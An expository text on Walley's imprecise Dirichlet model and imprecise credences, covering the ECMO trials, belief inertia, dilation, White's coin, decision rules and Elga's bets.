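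*Extracorporeal circulation in neonatal respiratory failure* reports an early randomized trial that used "play the winner", a method that makes a treatment more likely to be assigned after it succeeds. Of the 12 babies, 11 received ECMO and survived, and one received conventional treatment and died. With s = 1, the model gives the next baby a survival probability between 0.92 and 1 on ECMO and between 0 and 0.5 on conventional treatment. The second interval is wide because it is based on a single baby.

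Ware reports a later trial with more balanced groups. In its randomized phase, 6 of 10 babies survived on conventional treatment and 9 of 9 on ECMO. The doctors then gave ECMO to 20 more babies, of whom 19 survived.

We can compare the treatments by using a separate model for each group, with two categories, "survives" and "dies". According to Bernard, Walley suggested s = 1 for each group, while Lee's version uses s = 2. The table applies both values of s to the randomized phase.

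| | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Next baby survives on conventional treatment | 0.55 to 0.64 | 0.50 to 0.67 |
| Next baby survives on ECMO | 0.90 to 1 | 0.82 to 1 |
| Difference between these probabilities (ECMO minus conventional) | 0.26 to 0.45 | 0.15 to 0.50 |
| ECMO has the higher true survival rate | 0.95 to 1 | 0.82 to 1 |

Under every prior in either set, the next baby has a better chance on ECMO. The last row is about whether ECMO would save a larger proportion of babies in the long run, and here the choice of s matters more. With s = 1, the upper probability that ECMO would not save a larger proportion is 0.054. Fisher's exact test, a standard significance test for tables of this kind, gives the same figure, and Bernard notes this agreement.

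Ware concluded that ECMO improves survival. Someone using the model with s = 2 would be less sure from these 19 babies alone. But they would also leave out the decades of high mortality on conventional treatment, because the model starts from ignorance about both treatments. That is a strange assumption for doctors who had used conventional treatment for years.

Walley also asked when the randomized trials should have ended. *Using imprecise probabilities to address the questions of inference and decision* (Gurrin, Sly and Burton, 2002) explains why this is an ethical question. A patient with a life-threatening illness can benefit only from the treatment they receive, even if the trial later shows that the other one is better. The paper uses imprecise probabilities to define *equipoise*, the state of balance that makes random assignment acceptable, and to decide when the next patient should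 refuse random assignment and choose a treatment.

A simple rule would be to continue until the interval for the difference in survival no longer includes zero, so that every prior favours the same treatment. Suppose the two groups are the same size. With s = 1, the lower limit for the treatment with more survivors is above the upper limit for the other once it leads by two survivors. With s = 2, it needs a lead of three. Someone with a single prior that treats both groups alike would favour a treatment after a lead of one.

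The interval therefore leaves only a little room for continuing a trial ethically. The required lead stays the same however large the groups are, so with s = 1 a trial would stop at 502 survivors out of 1,000 on one treatment and 500 out of 1,000 on the other, a gap that chance often produces. The rule protects the next patient's interests but gives later patients little assurance. We could instead wait until the lower probability that one treatment has the higher true survival rate passes some threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, Ware's randomized data would be enough to stop the trial with s = 1 but not with s = 2.

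Under either rule, the doctors could check the results after every baby without changing what the intervals mean, because the intervals do not depend on the plan for stopping.

Later evidence supported ECMO. In *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation for severe respiratory failure in newborn infants*, a review of the trials, Elbourne (2002) concluded that it significantly improves survival in mature babies whose lung failure may be reversible. Elbourne also reported that nearly half of the children had died or were severely disabled by age four. An interval of 0.90 to 1 for "the next baby" therefore applies only to a baby like those already in the trial, just as the intervals for the marbles assume that every draw comes from the same well-shaken bag.

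## Does Walley's model start from real ignorance and learn at a sensible rate?

Walley admitted every set of shares because someone who knows nothing about the bag has no reason to prefer one set to another. But that person seems to have no reason to prefer s = 2 to s = 200 either. Suppose they admit every value of s up to some limit. If red has a share t of the imaginary draws, its probability after Walley's six draws is (1 + st)/(6 + s). The interval for red therefore widens as the limit rises.

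| Largest s admitted | After 1 red in 6 draws | After 1,000 reds in 6,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.125 to 0.375 | 0.167 to 0.167 |
| 100 | 0.009 to 0.953 | 0.164 to 0.180 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 to 0.9995 | 0.063 to 0.688 |
| No limit | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

With no limit on s, the interval stays at 0 to 1 after any number of draws, because some priors will always have far more imaginary draws than real ones. Philosophers call this *belief inertia*. Bernard points out that mixtures of Dirichlet priors can approximate any prior over the proportions, so removing the limit on s amounts to admitting every prior. Walley knew about the problem. According to Piatti and colleagues, his 1991 book shows that vacuous prior beliefs stay vacuous whatever the type and amount of data.

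### Four billion green marbles

Rinard (2013), in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, gives a simpler example. Either all the marbles in an urn are green or exactly one tenth of them are, and you have no information about which. Suppose you therefore give "all green" the interval from 0 to 1. Someone then draws a marble at random, and it is green. A function in your credal set that gave "all green" the probability r now gives it

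r / (0.1 + 0.9r).

Each green marble multiplies the odds on "all green" by ten. After six green marbles, a function that started at 1/2 has reached 0.999999, one that started at one in a million has reached only about 1/2, and one that started at one in a trillion has reached only about one in a million. However many green marbles appear, for any value between 0 and 1 some function in the set started low enough to be at that value now, so the interval is still 0 to 1 after four billion of them. Excluding functions that start at exactly 0 or 1 doesn't help, since none of these functions did.

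It is hard to deny Rinard's claim that after so many green marbles you should at least be more confident that they are all green than that they are not. Every function that initially gives "all green" a probability strictly between 0 and 1 will eventually approach certainty, but the set always contains others whose probability has barely risen.

Vallinder discusses James Joyce's response to a similar case, a coin of unknown bias, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*. Joyce accepts that a person who knows nothing about the coin can't learn from tossing it, because "a prerequisite for learning is to have prior views" about how the results should change one's beliefs. Joyce also mentions, but doesn't endorse, a possible solution, which is to exclude priors that give no probability to some range of biases and priors that make heads almost certain or almost impossible on the first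 toss.

Vallinder proves that this doesn't work. Suppose every prior must give the first toss a probability of heads between 0.1 and 0.9, and the coin then lands heads 500 times in 1,000. A Dirichlet prior with an average of 0.83 and a strength of 10,000 meets both of Joyce's conditions, and afterwards it gives heads a probability of (8,300 + 500)/11,000, or 0.8. A strong enough prior can give any other value between 0.1 and 0.9, so the interval never narrows. Vallinder's suggestion of limiting the ratio between the prior's two parameters, one for heads and one for tails, doesn't make learning possible either, because it only restricts the prior's average and so the theorem still applies. Limiting the sum of the parameters, s, does allow learning.

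### How far inertia spreads

Vallinder argues that belief inertia affects nearly all our opinions if a credal set must contain every function compatible with the evidence. Before we have any evidence, very few functions are ruled out. We can require people to adopt an event's objective chance as their credence once they learn it, but this rule doesn't constrain their credence until then. So every contingent proposition starts with the interval from 0 to 1.

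Any of these intervals is then very hard to narrow. We can't learn the chance of heads from observed frequencies, as the coin example shows. The coin's symmetry would help only if we already knew that its size and the time of day make no difference. That is a contingent claim about physics, and it also has the interval from 0 to 1. We could defer to an expert only if we were already confident that they are one. Vallinder concludes that a person who follows this policy will have the interval from 0 to 1 for every proposition that their evidence neither entails nor rules out.

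Vallinder's argument is aimed at Joyce, but it also challenges Walley. Someone who has never looked in the bag has no more evidence for s = 2 than for a probability of exactly 1/2. Vallinder grants that any view that avoids inertia must go beyond the evidence, and suggests that the complaint against precise probabilities should be that they make us go *far* beyond it when smaller steps are possible. Walley can accept this, but he then has to defend how far his own model goes beyond the evidence.

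We could instead keep all the priors and change the way we update them. Vallinder considers a rule that discards any function that gave too low a probability to what we then observed. With a threshold of 0.05 in Rinard's example, learning that two draws were both green would eliminate every function that initially gave "all green" a probability below about 0.04, and the interval for "all green" would become 0.81 to 1. But if we learned of the two draws one at a time, the rule would discard nothing, because every function gives each green marble a probability of at least 0.1. The interval would stay at 0 to 1, even though we had seen the same two marbles.

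Elkin (2017), in *Imprecise Probability in Epistemology*, proposes that a completely ignorant person who gets some evidence should replace their extreme probabilities with whichever ones the evidence makes plausible. For example, if they learn that a coin is fair, they should replace 0 and 1 with 1/2. But Elkin knows of no precise rule for finding the plausible values in general, and those values are what we want to know after six draws from the bag.

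### What near-ignorance takes for granted

Walley avoids inertia by fixing s, but the starting state is then only *near-ignorance*. Before any draw, a person who uses his model assigns the interval from 0 to 1 to "the next marble is red" and to "the next ten marbles are all red", but assigns narrower intervals to some other propositions.

Consider the event that the first two marbles match. The first has colour j with probability t_j. If it does, the second has the same colour with probability (1 + st_j)/(1 + s). Multiplying these and adding over the colours gives the probability of a match:

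(1 + s·Σt_j²) / (1 + s).

With two colours, Σt_j² is smallest when each share is 1/2. If s = 2, the lowest possible probability of a match is therefore (1 + 1)/3 = 2/3. Someone using the model will pay 66 cents, before seeing any marbles, for a ticket that pays $1 if the first two match.

Part of this comes from how we draw the marbles. If a proportion θ of them are red and we put each one back after drawing it, two draws match with probability θ² + (1 − θ)², which is at least 1/2 whatever θ is. So even someone who allowed every prior would pay almost 50 cents. The rest comes from s, as the table shows.

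| Number of colours | Lowest probability of a match, all priors | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.09 |

Being willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the first two marbles match amounts to having an opinion about how people fill bags, and the buyer has no evidence for it. Suppose someone fills many large bags by tossing a fair coin for each marble and painting it red or blue. About half the marbles in each bag will be red, so the first two will match about half the time, and a person who buys a ticket on every bag will lose about 10 cents per bag on average. If each bag held marbles of only one colour, they would gain 40 cents per bag. Walley's view that the priors are only a mathematical device doesn't remove this opinion, since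 he interprets a lower probability as a buying price.

Carnap's λ had the same effect. With two colours and λ = 2, his method makes the probability of a match exactly 2/3. This is Walley's lower limit for s = 2, because a match is least probable when the shares are equal. So Walley's user expects uniformity at least as strongly as Carnap's does.

But increasing s only makes a person more cautious, while changing λ replaces one definite opinion about the bag with another. A person who changes λ from 2 to 10 will now sell tickets on a match at prices they would previously have paid for them. A person who increases s from 1 to 2 will accept only bets that they would also have accepted before, because every prior with s = 1 is a mixture of priors with s = 2. The mixture arises because a person's present opinion is the average of the opinions they might have after one more draw. Walley's user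 can therefore choose a larger s to reduce the effect of an unsupported opinion, though they will then learn more slowly, whereas changing λ does not give them this option.

### One imaginary marble, or two, or ten?

The main arguments for a small s are based on agreement with other methods. Bernard holds that the intervals should contain the answers given by the standard precise priors. For Perks's prior, this requires s to be at least 1. When predicting the next draw, s = 1 is enough to cover the Haldane, Perks, Jeffreys and Bayes–Laplace priors with two categories, and s = 2 is enough with three. No fixed s covers all four priors for every number of categories, because the strength of the Bayes–Laplace prior grows with that number.

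A better argument for s = 1 comes from confidence limits. Frequentist statisticians calculate these by rules that give correct limits in at least a stated proportion of repeated samples, whatever the bag contains. In 1964 Thatcher compared them with Bayesian limits for the number of successes in future trials. If drawing a red marble counts as a success, the upper limits always agree only if the prior adds one imaginary red marble and nothing else, and the lower limits only if it adds one imaginary marble that isn't red. No single prior makes both agree, and Thatcher wondered whether using more than one might be the solution. Bernard points out that these two priors are the extremes of Walley's set when s = 1.

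With s = 1, the probability after the six draws that at least half the marbles in the bag are red lies between 1/64 and 7/64, or 0.016 and 0.109. Depending on the stopping plan, the significance tests of this hypothesis gave 0.11, which is Walley's upper limit, or 0.03, which is inside his interval. Bernard shows that for two categories and a hypothesis of this kind, the interval for s = 1 always contains the results of the usual tests under several stopping plans, as well as those of the standard precise priors.

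This is a substantial reason not to go below s = 1, because the guarantee behind confidence limits doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about the bag, but it doesn't show that s = 1 is large enough. With s = 1, a person who has seen one blue marble will bet at nearly even odds that the next is blue, even if they think there could be hundreds of colours. With s = 2, the lower probability of blue falls from 1/2 to 1/3, which seems more reasonable, though still bold.

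Engineers have found s = 2 too small for a different reason. Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013), in *A Robust Bayesian Approach to Modelling Epistemic Uncertainty in Common-Cause Failure Models*, considered a system with four components, each able to do the job if the others fail, where the danger is that several will fail together. Of 36 recorded failures, 35 involved one component, one involved two, and none involved three or four. If an analyst began with an upper probability of 0.015 that any given failure would involve exactly three components, then with s = 2 these records would reduce it to about 0.0008. Troffaes and colleagues concluded that the model learns too fast when an outcome has not yet occurred, which is a serious fault when that outcome could disable the whole system.

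They recommended using a range for s instead of a single value. The upper end is the number of single failures needed to halve the analyst's upper probability for multiple failures. The lower end is the number of multiple failures needed to halve the analyst's lower probability for single failures. They suggested 10 for the upper end and 1 for the lower, since an analyst might need to see ten single failures to relax much but only one multiple failure to become alarmed. With this range, the upper probability for three components falls only to about 0.003.

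The complaint concerns an analyst who starts with an informed upper limit of 0.015. Someone who started from near-ignorance with s = 2 would have an upper probability of 2/38, or 0.053, after the same records, which is higher than the informed analyst's starting limit. A range for s wouldn't help this person either, because when the shares are unrestricted the largest s alone determines both ends of the interval for the next case. So the engineers' example doesn't show that Walley's model learns too fast from ignorance, though it does show that a sensible rate of learning can depend on how serious different mistakes would be. Someone who knows nothing about the bag can't work that out from the draws.

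### Marbles in poor light

So far we have assumed that everyone sees each marble's colour correctly. Piatti and colleagues ask what happens if people sometimes make mistakes. Suppose poor light creates a 1% chance of mistaking a red marble for one that isn't red, or the reverse. In Walley's model, the interval for red then stays at 0 to 1, however many marbles we see. With a single ordinary prior, the same chance of error makes little difference.

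This happens because some of the extreme priors make it almost certain that every marble in the bag is red. If we see colours perfectly, one blue marble refutes that hypothesis, so the upper limit for red falls after the first draw. If we can make mistakes, an all-red bag has about a one in 10 billion chance of producing five reports of "not red" and one of "red". If we start with a prior that gives red a share within a trillionth of 1, we will attribute all five "not red" reports to the bad light and still be almost certain that the next marble is red. More such reports would overcome this prior, but Walley's set contains others even closer to certainty.

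Piatti and colleagues state the condition exactly. Let L(θ) be the probability of the reports we received if the true proportions of the colours are θ. If L is continuous and greater than zero for every possible θ, then any quantity with vacuous limits before the reports has the same limits afterwards. This applies to every near-ignorant set of priors, not only to Walley's. For Walley's model and a finite list of possible reports, they also prove when learning does occur:

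- the upper probability of a colour falls below 1 if and only if we received at least one report that was impossible for a marble of that colour;
- its lower probability rises above 0 if and only if we received at least one report that was possible for that colour and impossible for every other.

The size of the error makes no difference, provided it isn't zero. Rinard's urn fits the same pattern. You could draw a green marble whether all the marbles are green or only a tenth of them, so drawing one can't rule out either hypothesis. If the alternative had been that none were green, a single green marble would have settled the question.

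This is the most damaging result for Walley's model, because few real observations are free from error. Piatti and colleagues give the example of a medical test that is occasionally positive for a healthy patient and negative for a sick one. Someone who starts from near-ignorance about how common the disease is will learn nothing about its prevalence, however many people they test.

Piatti and colleagues object to one way of avoiding the problem, which is to apply the model to the reports instead of the marbles and then correct for the errors. They say this can produce probabilities outside the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the error rate is 10% in both directions and none of the reports is "red". The model gives a lower probability of 0 that the next report will be "red", but even a bag with no red marbles would produce such reports a tenth of the time. The correction turns 0 into (0 − 0.1)/0.8,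 which is −0.125.

In practice, people who use the model ignore the possibility of error, and Piatti and colleagues acknowledge that their results have often been useful. They leave this conflict between theory and practice as an open problem. They also report preliminary experiments in which learning became possible once they excluded priors too close to certainty. This repair is attractive, since there is little reason to keep a prior that attributes every contrary observation to the light. But someone has to decide which priors are too close to certainty, and if every colour must have some minimum share, the probabilities will again depend on how many colours we list.

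### The published discussion and the colour wheel

Coolen and Augustin list the main objections statisticians raised when Walley presented his model in 1996. Some discussants thought the lower probability that the second marble matches the first, 1/(1 + s), was surprisingly high. Others objected that the interval for a colour depends only on how often it has come up and on the number of draws. They also objected that the model gives "yellow" and "any colour we haven't yet seen" the same interval, although the second covers far more possibilities. Several discussants felt that the model was not cautious enough. Coolen and Augustin say that Walley mentioned and shared some of these concerns, and that he ended his paper by challenging other researchers to develop alternative methods and report their numerical answers.

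Their own method, the wheel of colours, was a response to that challenge. The table compares its answers with Walley's.

| Event | Walley, s = 1 | Walley, s = 2 | Wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue, after one blue marble | 0.50 to 1 | 0.33 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Blue, after three blue marbles in a row | 0.75 to 1 | 0.60 to 1 | 0.67 to 1 |
| Red, after Walley's six draws | 0.14 to 0.29 | 0.13 to 0.38 | 0 to 0.33 |
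| Yellow, after the same six draws | 0 to 0.14 | 0 to 0.25 | 0 to 0.17 |
| Any unseen colour, after the same six draws | 0 to 0.14 | 0 to 0.25 | 0 to 0.50 |

The wheel answers the first objection completely, since a single blue marble doesn't commit anyone to betting on a second. A colour's lower probability stays at 0 until that colour has come up twice, because any higher figure would require an assumption about how many colours there are. The method also distinguishes yellow from unseen colours in general. But it is sometimes less cautious than Walley's model. After three or more blue marbles in a row, its lower probability for another blue is higher than Walley's with s = 2. It also does little to answer the objection about counts, since red has the interval from 0 to 1/3 whether the other five marbles were all blue or all of different colours.

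Coolen and Augustin acknowledge that Walley's model can be used to answer a much wider range of questions than theirs. Their model concerns only the next marble, so it gives no probability that at least half the bag is red. It also has no way as simple as Walley's to include what a person already knows. Its users don't have to choose s, but they must accept that each colour occupies a single segment of the wheel. Without that assumption, Coolen and Augustin note, the method would give the interval from 0 to 1 for every event that is neither certain nor impossible, however many marbles we had seen.

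## Is the interval from 0 to 1 a reasonable state of belief and guide to action?

Walley's model avoids vacuous probabilities for some events so that its users can learn, but before the first draw it still assigns the interval from 0 to 1 to "the next marble is red". Philosophers have objected to this interval for reasons unrelated to learning. Some of their objections apply equally to an interval from 0.4 to 0.6, and others apply only to intervals that reach 0 and 1.

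James Joyce is the interval's best-known defender in philosophy. According to Anna Mahtani's handbook chapter *Imprecise Probabilities*, he holds that credences must be no sharper than the evidence justifies. If you know only that a coin's chance of heads is between 0.2 and 0.8, your credence in heads should cover that whole range. But if you also know that the coin came at random from a bag in which every coin biased towards heads had a partner equally biased towards tails, Joyce permits a credence of exactly 1/2. So he thinks ignorance of the chance calls for a wide interval only if you also lack evidence about how to weigh the possible chances against one another, as you do with Walley's bag.

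### GREEN and MYSTERY

Rinard describes two urns. You are certain that the first, GREEN, holds only green marbles, and you know nothing about the colours of the marbles in the second, MYSTERY. Someone draws a marble from each. You should be certain, or nearly so, that the marble from GREEN is green, and nowhere near certain that the marble from MYSTERY is. So you should be more confident that the first marble is green than that the second is.

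Rinard treats each function in a credal set as one way of making your opinions precise. On this reading, you are definitely more confident in p than in q only if every function gives p a higher probability than q. If your interval for MYSTERY runs from 0 to 1, one of your functions assigns probability 1 to the marble from MYSTERY being green. That function gives a green marble the same probability for both urns, so you are not definitely more confident about GREEN.

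Leaving out the endpoints 0 and 1 doesn't help. Rinard adds a third urn, GREENEXCEPT, which holds a million marbles, all green except one white, so the probability of drawing a green marble is 0.999999. You should surely be more confident of drawing green from this urn than from MYSTERY too, but an interval that includes every number between 0 and 1 includes some above 0.999999.

The argument depends on requiring every probability function to rank GREEN higher. Rinard supports her comparison by saying that a rational person would clearly prefer a gift of $10,000 if the marble from GREEN is green to the same gift if the marble from MYSTERY is green. But a person with vacuous probabilities about MYSTERY would have the same preference, because only the first gift is certain to pay. They would pay almost $10,000 for the first and nothing for the second. For this preference, it is enough that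 some functions rank GREEN higher and none ranks it lower.

GREENEXCEPT is harder for the defender. Suppose the person holds the gift that depends on MYSTERY and can exchange it for one that depends on GREENEXCEPT. Under a function that gives green from MYSTERY the probability m, the exchange is worth $10,000 × (0.999999 − m), which ranges from a loss of one cent to a gain of $9,999.99. The person is therefore undecided about a free exchange, but would accept it if we added two cents. Most people would not need the two cents, so Rinard has found a real fault in the vacuous interval, though its practical cost here is tiny.

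Rinard says her conclusion holds only if we read credal sets as she does, but she knows of no other reading that would save the wide interval. Walley's betting interpretation is a candidate, since he didn't regard the functions in a credal set as possible precise opinions. On his interpretation, a person whose lower probability is 0 is far from certain, because they won't pay anything for a ticket. This answers the argument about GREEN but not the problem of the two cents.

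Rinard suggests that we could describe your attitude to MYSTERY by the interval from 0.00001 to 0.99999, if we mean only that no number outside it is your credence. Narrower intervals might be accurate too, and she doubts that any formal description can be both fully accurate and as specific as possible. But we can't assign this interval to every colour on every list, because any lower probability above 0 becomes incoherent once the list is long enough. A person who keeps the endpoints away from 0 and 1 must give up treating all colours alike however finely we divide them. Anyone with an interval such as 0.2 to 0.6 for MYSTERY can accept everything Rinard says about the three urns.

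### Two colours or ten

Wilcox (2019), in *An Argument for the Principle of Indifference*, compares two urns. Every ball in the first is black or white, while a ball in the second may be any of ten colours, including black and white. You know nothing about the proportions in either urn, and someone draws a ball from each. Wilcox thinks you should be more confident that the first ball is black, because there are more colours the second could be, and that you should pick the first ball if picking a black one would win you a million dollars. Vacuous probabilities give "black" the interval from 0 to 1 in both cases.

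A defender could drop the endpoints and keep only functions that make black less probable for the second ball. Wilcox replies that the same judgement applies to all ten colours. If a function gives "the first ball is black" a probability of 0.1, it would have to give each colour of the second ball less than 0.1. Ten such probabilities add up to less than 1, so no function can do this.

This argument excludes vacuous probabilities for the first ball, but it doesn't require precise ones. Suppose black and white each have the interval from 0.3 to 0.7 for the first ball, and each of the ten colours has the interval from 0.02 to 0.25 for the second. Every probability function in this state then gives each colour of the second ball a lower probability than either colour of the first. Wilcox also argues for exact equality on other grounds, including that the principle of indifference explains our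 judgement about the urns and that we should treat relevantly similar cases alike. Giving the ten colours equal intervals would meet that second demand as well as giving them equal numbers would.

Wilcox limits the principle to cases with a "uniquely correct partition", but doesn't claim to define the phrase. A marble hidden in someone's hand has no such partition, because we can list its possible colours as "green, not green" or as "green, red, neither". The argument therefore doesn't apply to Walley's bag, where we made up the list ourselves. In the two-urn case, the person who prepared the urns supplied both lists. Wilcox stipulates that we know nothing about this person's habits, but it is hard not to think that someone who mentions ten colours has probably used several. If a computer had generated the lists at random, the preference for the first urn might be weaker.

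### Two coins that may be linked

Another objection concerns how imprecise credences change in response to evidence. *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (Wasserman and Seidenfeld 1994) gives an example that also appears in Walley's 1991 book. Someone tosses a coin twice. You know that each toss has probability 1/2 of landing heads, but you don't know whether the tosses are independent or whether some mechanism makes them always match or always differ.

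Let x be the probability that both tosses land heads. Since each toss has probability 1/2 of heads, x fixes the other three probabilities.

| | Second toss heads | Second toss tails |
|---|---|---|
| First toss heads | x | 1/2 − x |
| First toss tails | 1/2 − x | x |

If the tosses always match, x is 1/2. If they are independent, it is 1/4, and if they always differ, it is 0. You have no evidence about the connection, so your credal set allows every value from 0 to 1/2.

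Suppose you now see the first toss land heads. The probability that the second lands heads becomes x divided by 1/2, or 2x, which can be anything from 0 to 1. If the first lands tails instead, it becomes 1 − 2x, which also covers the whole range. So your credence in heads on the second toss starts at exactly 1/2 and spreads to the interval from 0 to 1 whichever way the first toss lands. Statisticians call this *dilation*.

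Dilation can cost you money. Suppose a 40-cent ticket pays $1 if the second toss lands heads. Before the first toss, you value the ticket at 50 cents, so you should buy it. After seeing the first toss, you are no longer willing to pay even a cent for it. If you wait and then decline, looking at the first toss has cost you a bet that you valued at 10 cents, and you could have predicted this. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a precise Bayesian never has a reason to avoid free information before making a decision. Wasserman and Seidenfeld mention two researchers who encountered dilation in an expert system and suggested not collecting the information that caused it.

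In a published comment on their paper, Constantinos Goutis explains that you knew less at the start than your credence of 1/2 suggested. Your probability that both tosses would land heads already had an interval, from 0 to 1/2, but you didn't notice it while you looked only at the second toss. In his words, "dilation does not introduce any new uncertainty, but it helps revealing it". This explains well why the interval widens and makes the widening look less like a mistake, but you still lose the chance to make a bet that you thought was worth making.

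Narrower intervals don't avoid the problem. Wasserman and Seidenfeld show that if a person has an imprecise probability for an event and can toss independent fair coins, then some event will dilate. Wasserman found this kind of result unacceptable. Even so, he and Seidenfeld told statisticians who use sets of priors not to worry for the time being, because nobody had measured how often dilation affects the events people care about.

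### White's painted coin

Roger White, a defender of the principle of indifference, used dilation to argue against imprecise credences. In a version of his example adapted to the bag, a friend draws a marble and looks at it without showing you. The friend paints over both faces of a fair coin so that you can't tell heads from tails. Then they write whichever is true, "red" or "not red", on the heads side, and the false one on the tails side. You know all this. The friend tosses the coin and it lands with "red" facing up.

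If the marble is red, the word "red" is on the heads side, so the coin has landed heads. If the marble isn't red, the coin has landed tails. So you must now have the same credence in "heads" as in "the marble is red". Before the toss, your credence was exactly 1/2 for heads and the interval from 0 to 1 for red.

Suppose a function in your credal set gives red the probability r. The coin lands "red" up in two ways:

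- the marble is red and the coin lands heads, with probability r/2;
- the marble is not red and the coin lands tails, with probability (1 − r)/2.

These add up to 1/2, so the probability of heads after you see "red" is r/2 divided by 1/2, which is r. Your credence in heads therefore spreads to the interval from 0 to 1, while your credence in red doesn't change. If the coin had landed "not red" up, the probability of heads would have been 1 − r, which also ranges from 0 to 1.

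White found this absurd. You know that the coin is fair, and the word "red" seems to be no evidence of which way it landed. You could also have predicted that your credence would spread whichever word came up. Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle requires your present credence to agree with the credence you expect to have later. By that principle, your credence in heads should have been the interval from 0 to 1 all along, which is odd for a coin you know is fair.

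Joyce denies that the word is irrelevant. Mahtani illustrates his reply by replacing the unknown proposition with "you have just won the lottery". You are almost certain that this is false, so you expect the friend to have written it on the tails side. If you see that side face up, you should be almost certain that the coin landed tails. The word is irrelevant to the coin only if r is exactly 1/2. If you have no idea what r should be, you don't know whether the word favours heads or tails, or how strongly, and the wide interval expresses this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with a group of people with precise but different credences in red. They would all start with 1/2 for heads and disagree widely after the toss, although none of them had reasoned badly.

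The encyclopedia also offers an answer about Reflection. The interval for heads is the same after either word, but the two credal sets differ. A function with r = 0.9 gives heads 0.9 after "red" and 0.1 after "not red". The two words were equally probable, so the average is 1/2, the function's starting value. Each function therefore obeys the principle, even though the interval as a whole does not. Topey argues in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* that the conflict is real, because Joyce's account combined with Reflection can lead to inconsistent beliefs. He concludes that defenders must either give a strong reason to reject Reflection or accept precise credences in White's case.

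Joyce's reply is convincing about the evidence, since the lottery example shows that the word can matter a great deal. But it leaves the same practical difficulty as with the two linked tosses. Before the toss, you would have paid 49 cents for a ticket on heads, knowing that you wouldn't want it afterwards. The size of this difficulty depends on the width of your interval. Someone who started with 0.4 to 0.6 for red would finish with 0.4 to 0.6 for heads, and would still pay 39 cents for the ticket.

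### Three rules for choosing

A person with vacuous probabilities for red still has to choose when someone offers them a bet, so they need a rule that goes beyond their betting dispositions. Suppose they can have one of four things for free and value each extra dollar equally.

| Option | If red | If not red | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket on "red" | $10 | $0 | $0 | $10 |
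| Ticket on "not red" | $0 | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| $4 in cash | $4 | $4 | $4 | $4 |
| $3 in cash | $3 | $3 | $3 | $3 |

*Maximality*, the rule associated with Walley, rejects an option only if a single other option has a higher expected value on every function in the credal set. It rejects the $3, which is always worse than the $4. It permits the other three options, because each ticket is worth more than $4 on some functions and less on others.

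Levi's rule, *E-admissibility*, permits an option only if it has the highest expected value on at least one probability function. If red has probability r, the tickets have expected values of 10r and 10(1 − r) dollars. At least one of these is always $5 or more, so $4 is never the best choice and E-admissibility permits only the two tickets. Levi added further conditions that depend on the person's values.

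The worst-case rule compares the lowest expected values and chooses the option for which this is highest. It selects the $4.

The three rules agree more closely if the person can toss a fair coin to decide which ticket to take. The toss has an expected value of $5 whether or not the marble is red. This is more than the $4 in cash under every probability function, so maximality now rules out the cash, and the worst-case rule selects the toss.

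The worst-case rule can also explain a common pattern of choices that no precise credences allow. The economist Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red marbles and 60 others, each blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people prefer a ticket on red to a ticket on blue, and also prefer a ticket on "not red" to a ticket on "not blue". The first preference requires red to be more probable than blue, and the second requires the opposite. Red has a probability of 1/3, while the probability of blue could be anywhere from 0 to 2/3. "Not red" has a probability of 2/3, while the probability of "not blue" could be anywhere from 1/3 to 1. The popular choice has the higher minimum probability of winning in both cases, so the worst-case rule favors it. According to the encyclopedia, some experiments have found this pattern to be rarer than people usually suppose.

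With a vacuous interval, all three rules give poor guidance about a single bet at very favourable odds. Suppose a ticket costs one cent and pays $1 million if the marble is red. Its lowest expected value is a loss of one cent, so the worst-case rule requires the person to refuse it, and the other two rules permit refusal. If the person's lower probability were one in ten million, the lowest expected value would be a gain of about nine cents, and all three rules would require buying the ticket. The objective Bayesian Jon Williamson argues that imprecise credences lead to paralysis. Defenders reply that the theory is meant to represent being unable to compare some options. This reply is reasonable for a ticket that costs 40 cents and pays a dollar, but much less reasonable for the million-dollar ticket.

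### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that no rule for choosing can make imprecise credences acceptable. In his opening example, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a smaller tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and you are asked how confident you should be that the next object will be toothpaste. Elga accepts that it is tempting to answer with an interval, such as 10% to 80%. He then considers two bets on some proposition H.

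- Bet A: you lose $10 if H is true and win $15 if it is false.
- Bet B: you win $15 if H is true and lose $10 if it is false.

You know that you will receive both offers, one right after the other, and that your opinion about H won't change in between. If you accept both, you are certain to gain $5. Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational person will accept at least one, because refusing both is worse than accepting both, whether or not H is true.

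A person with a precise credence p always accepts at least one of the bets. Bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25p dollars, which is positive if p is below 0.6. Bet B has an expected value of 25p − 10 dollars, which is positive if p is above 0.4. Every value of p meets at least one of these conditions. But for someone with the interval from 0.1 to 0.8, each bet has a positive expected value on some of their probability functions and a negative one on others. Maximality and E-admissibility permit them to refuse A and then refuse B. The worst-case rule, applied to each bet separately, requires them to refuse both.

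Elga's point applies to every imprecise credence, but the size of the certain gain a person can miss depends on the width of the interval. Each of his bets amounts to paying $10 for a ticket worth $25, or 40 cents for a ticket worth a dollar. A person with the interval from 0.45 to 0.55 would accept both. But at 48 cents per ticket they could refuse both and miss a certain gain of 4 cents. In general, the lower probabilities of H and "not H" add up to 1 minus the width of the interval, so the person can miss a certain gain of almost the width multiplied by what the winning ticket pays. With vacuous probabilities, they could refuse two tickets at a cent each, one of which must pay a dollar.

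One way to prevent this is to bet as if the midpoint of the interval were a precise credence. Elga objects that this removes the reason for having an interval. If the evidence doesn't justify a credence of exactly 45% in toothpaste, it is hard to see how it could justify paying exactly $45 for a $100 ticket. The midpoint rule does even worse with vacuous probabilities. It values $1 tickets on "red", "blue" and "other" at 50 cents each, so a person would pay nearly $1.50 for three tickets that together pay $1.

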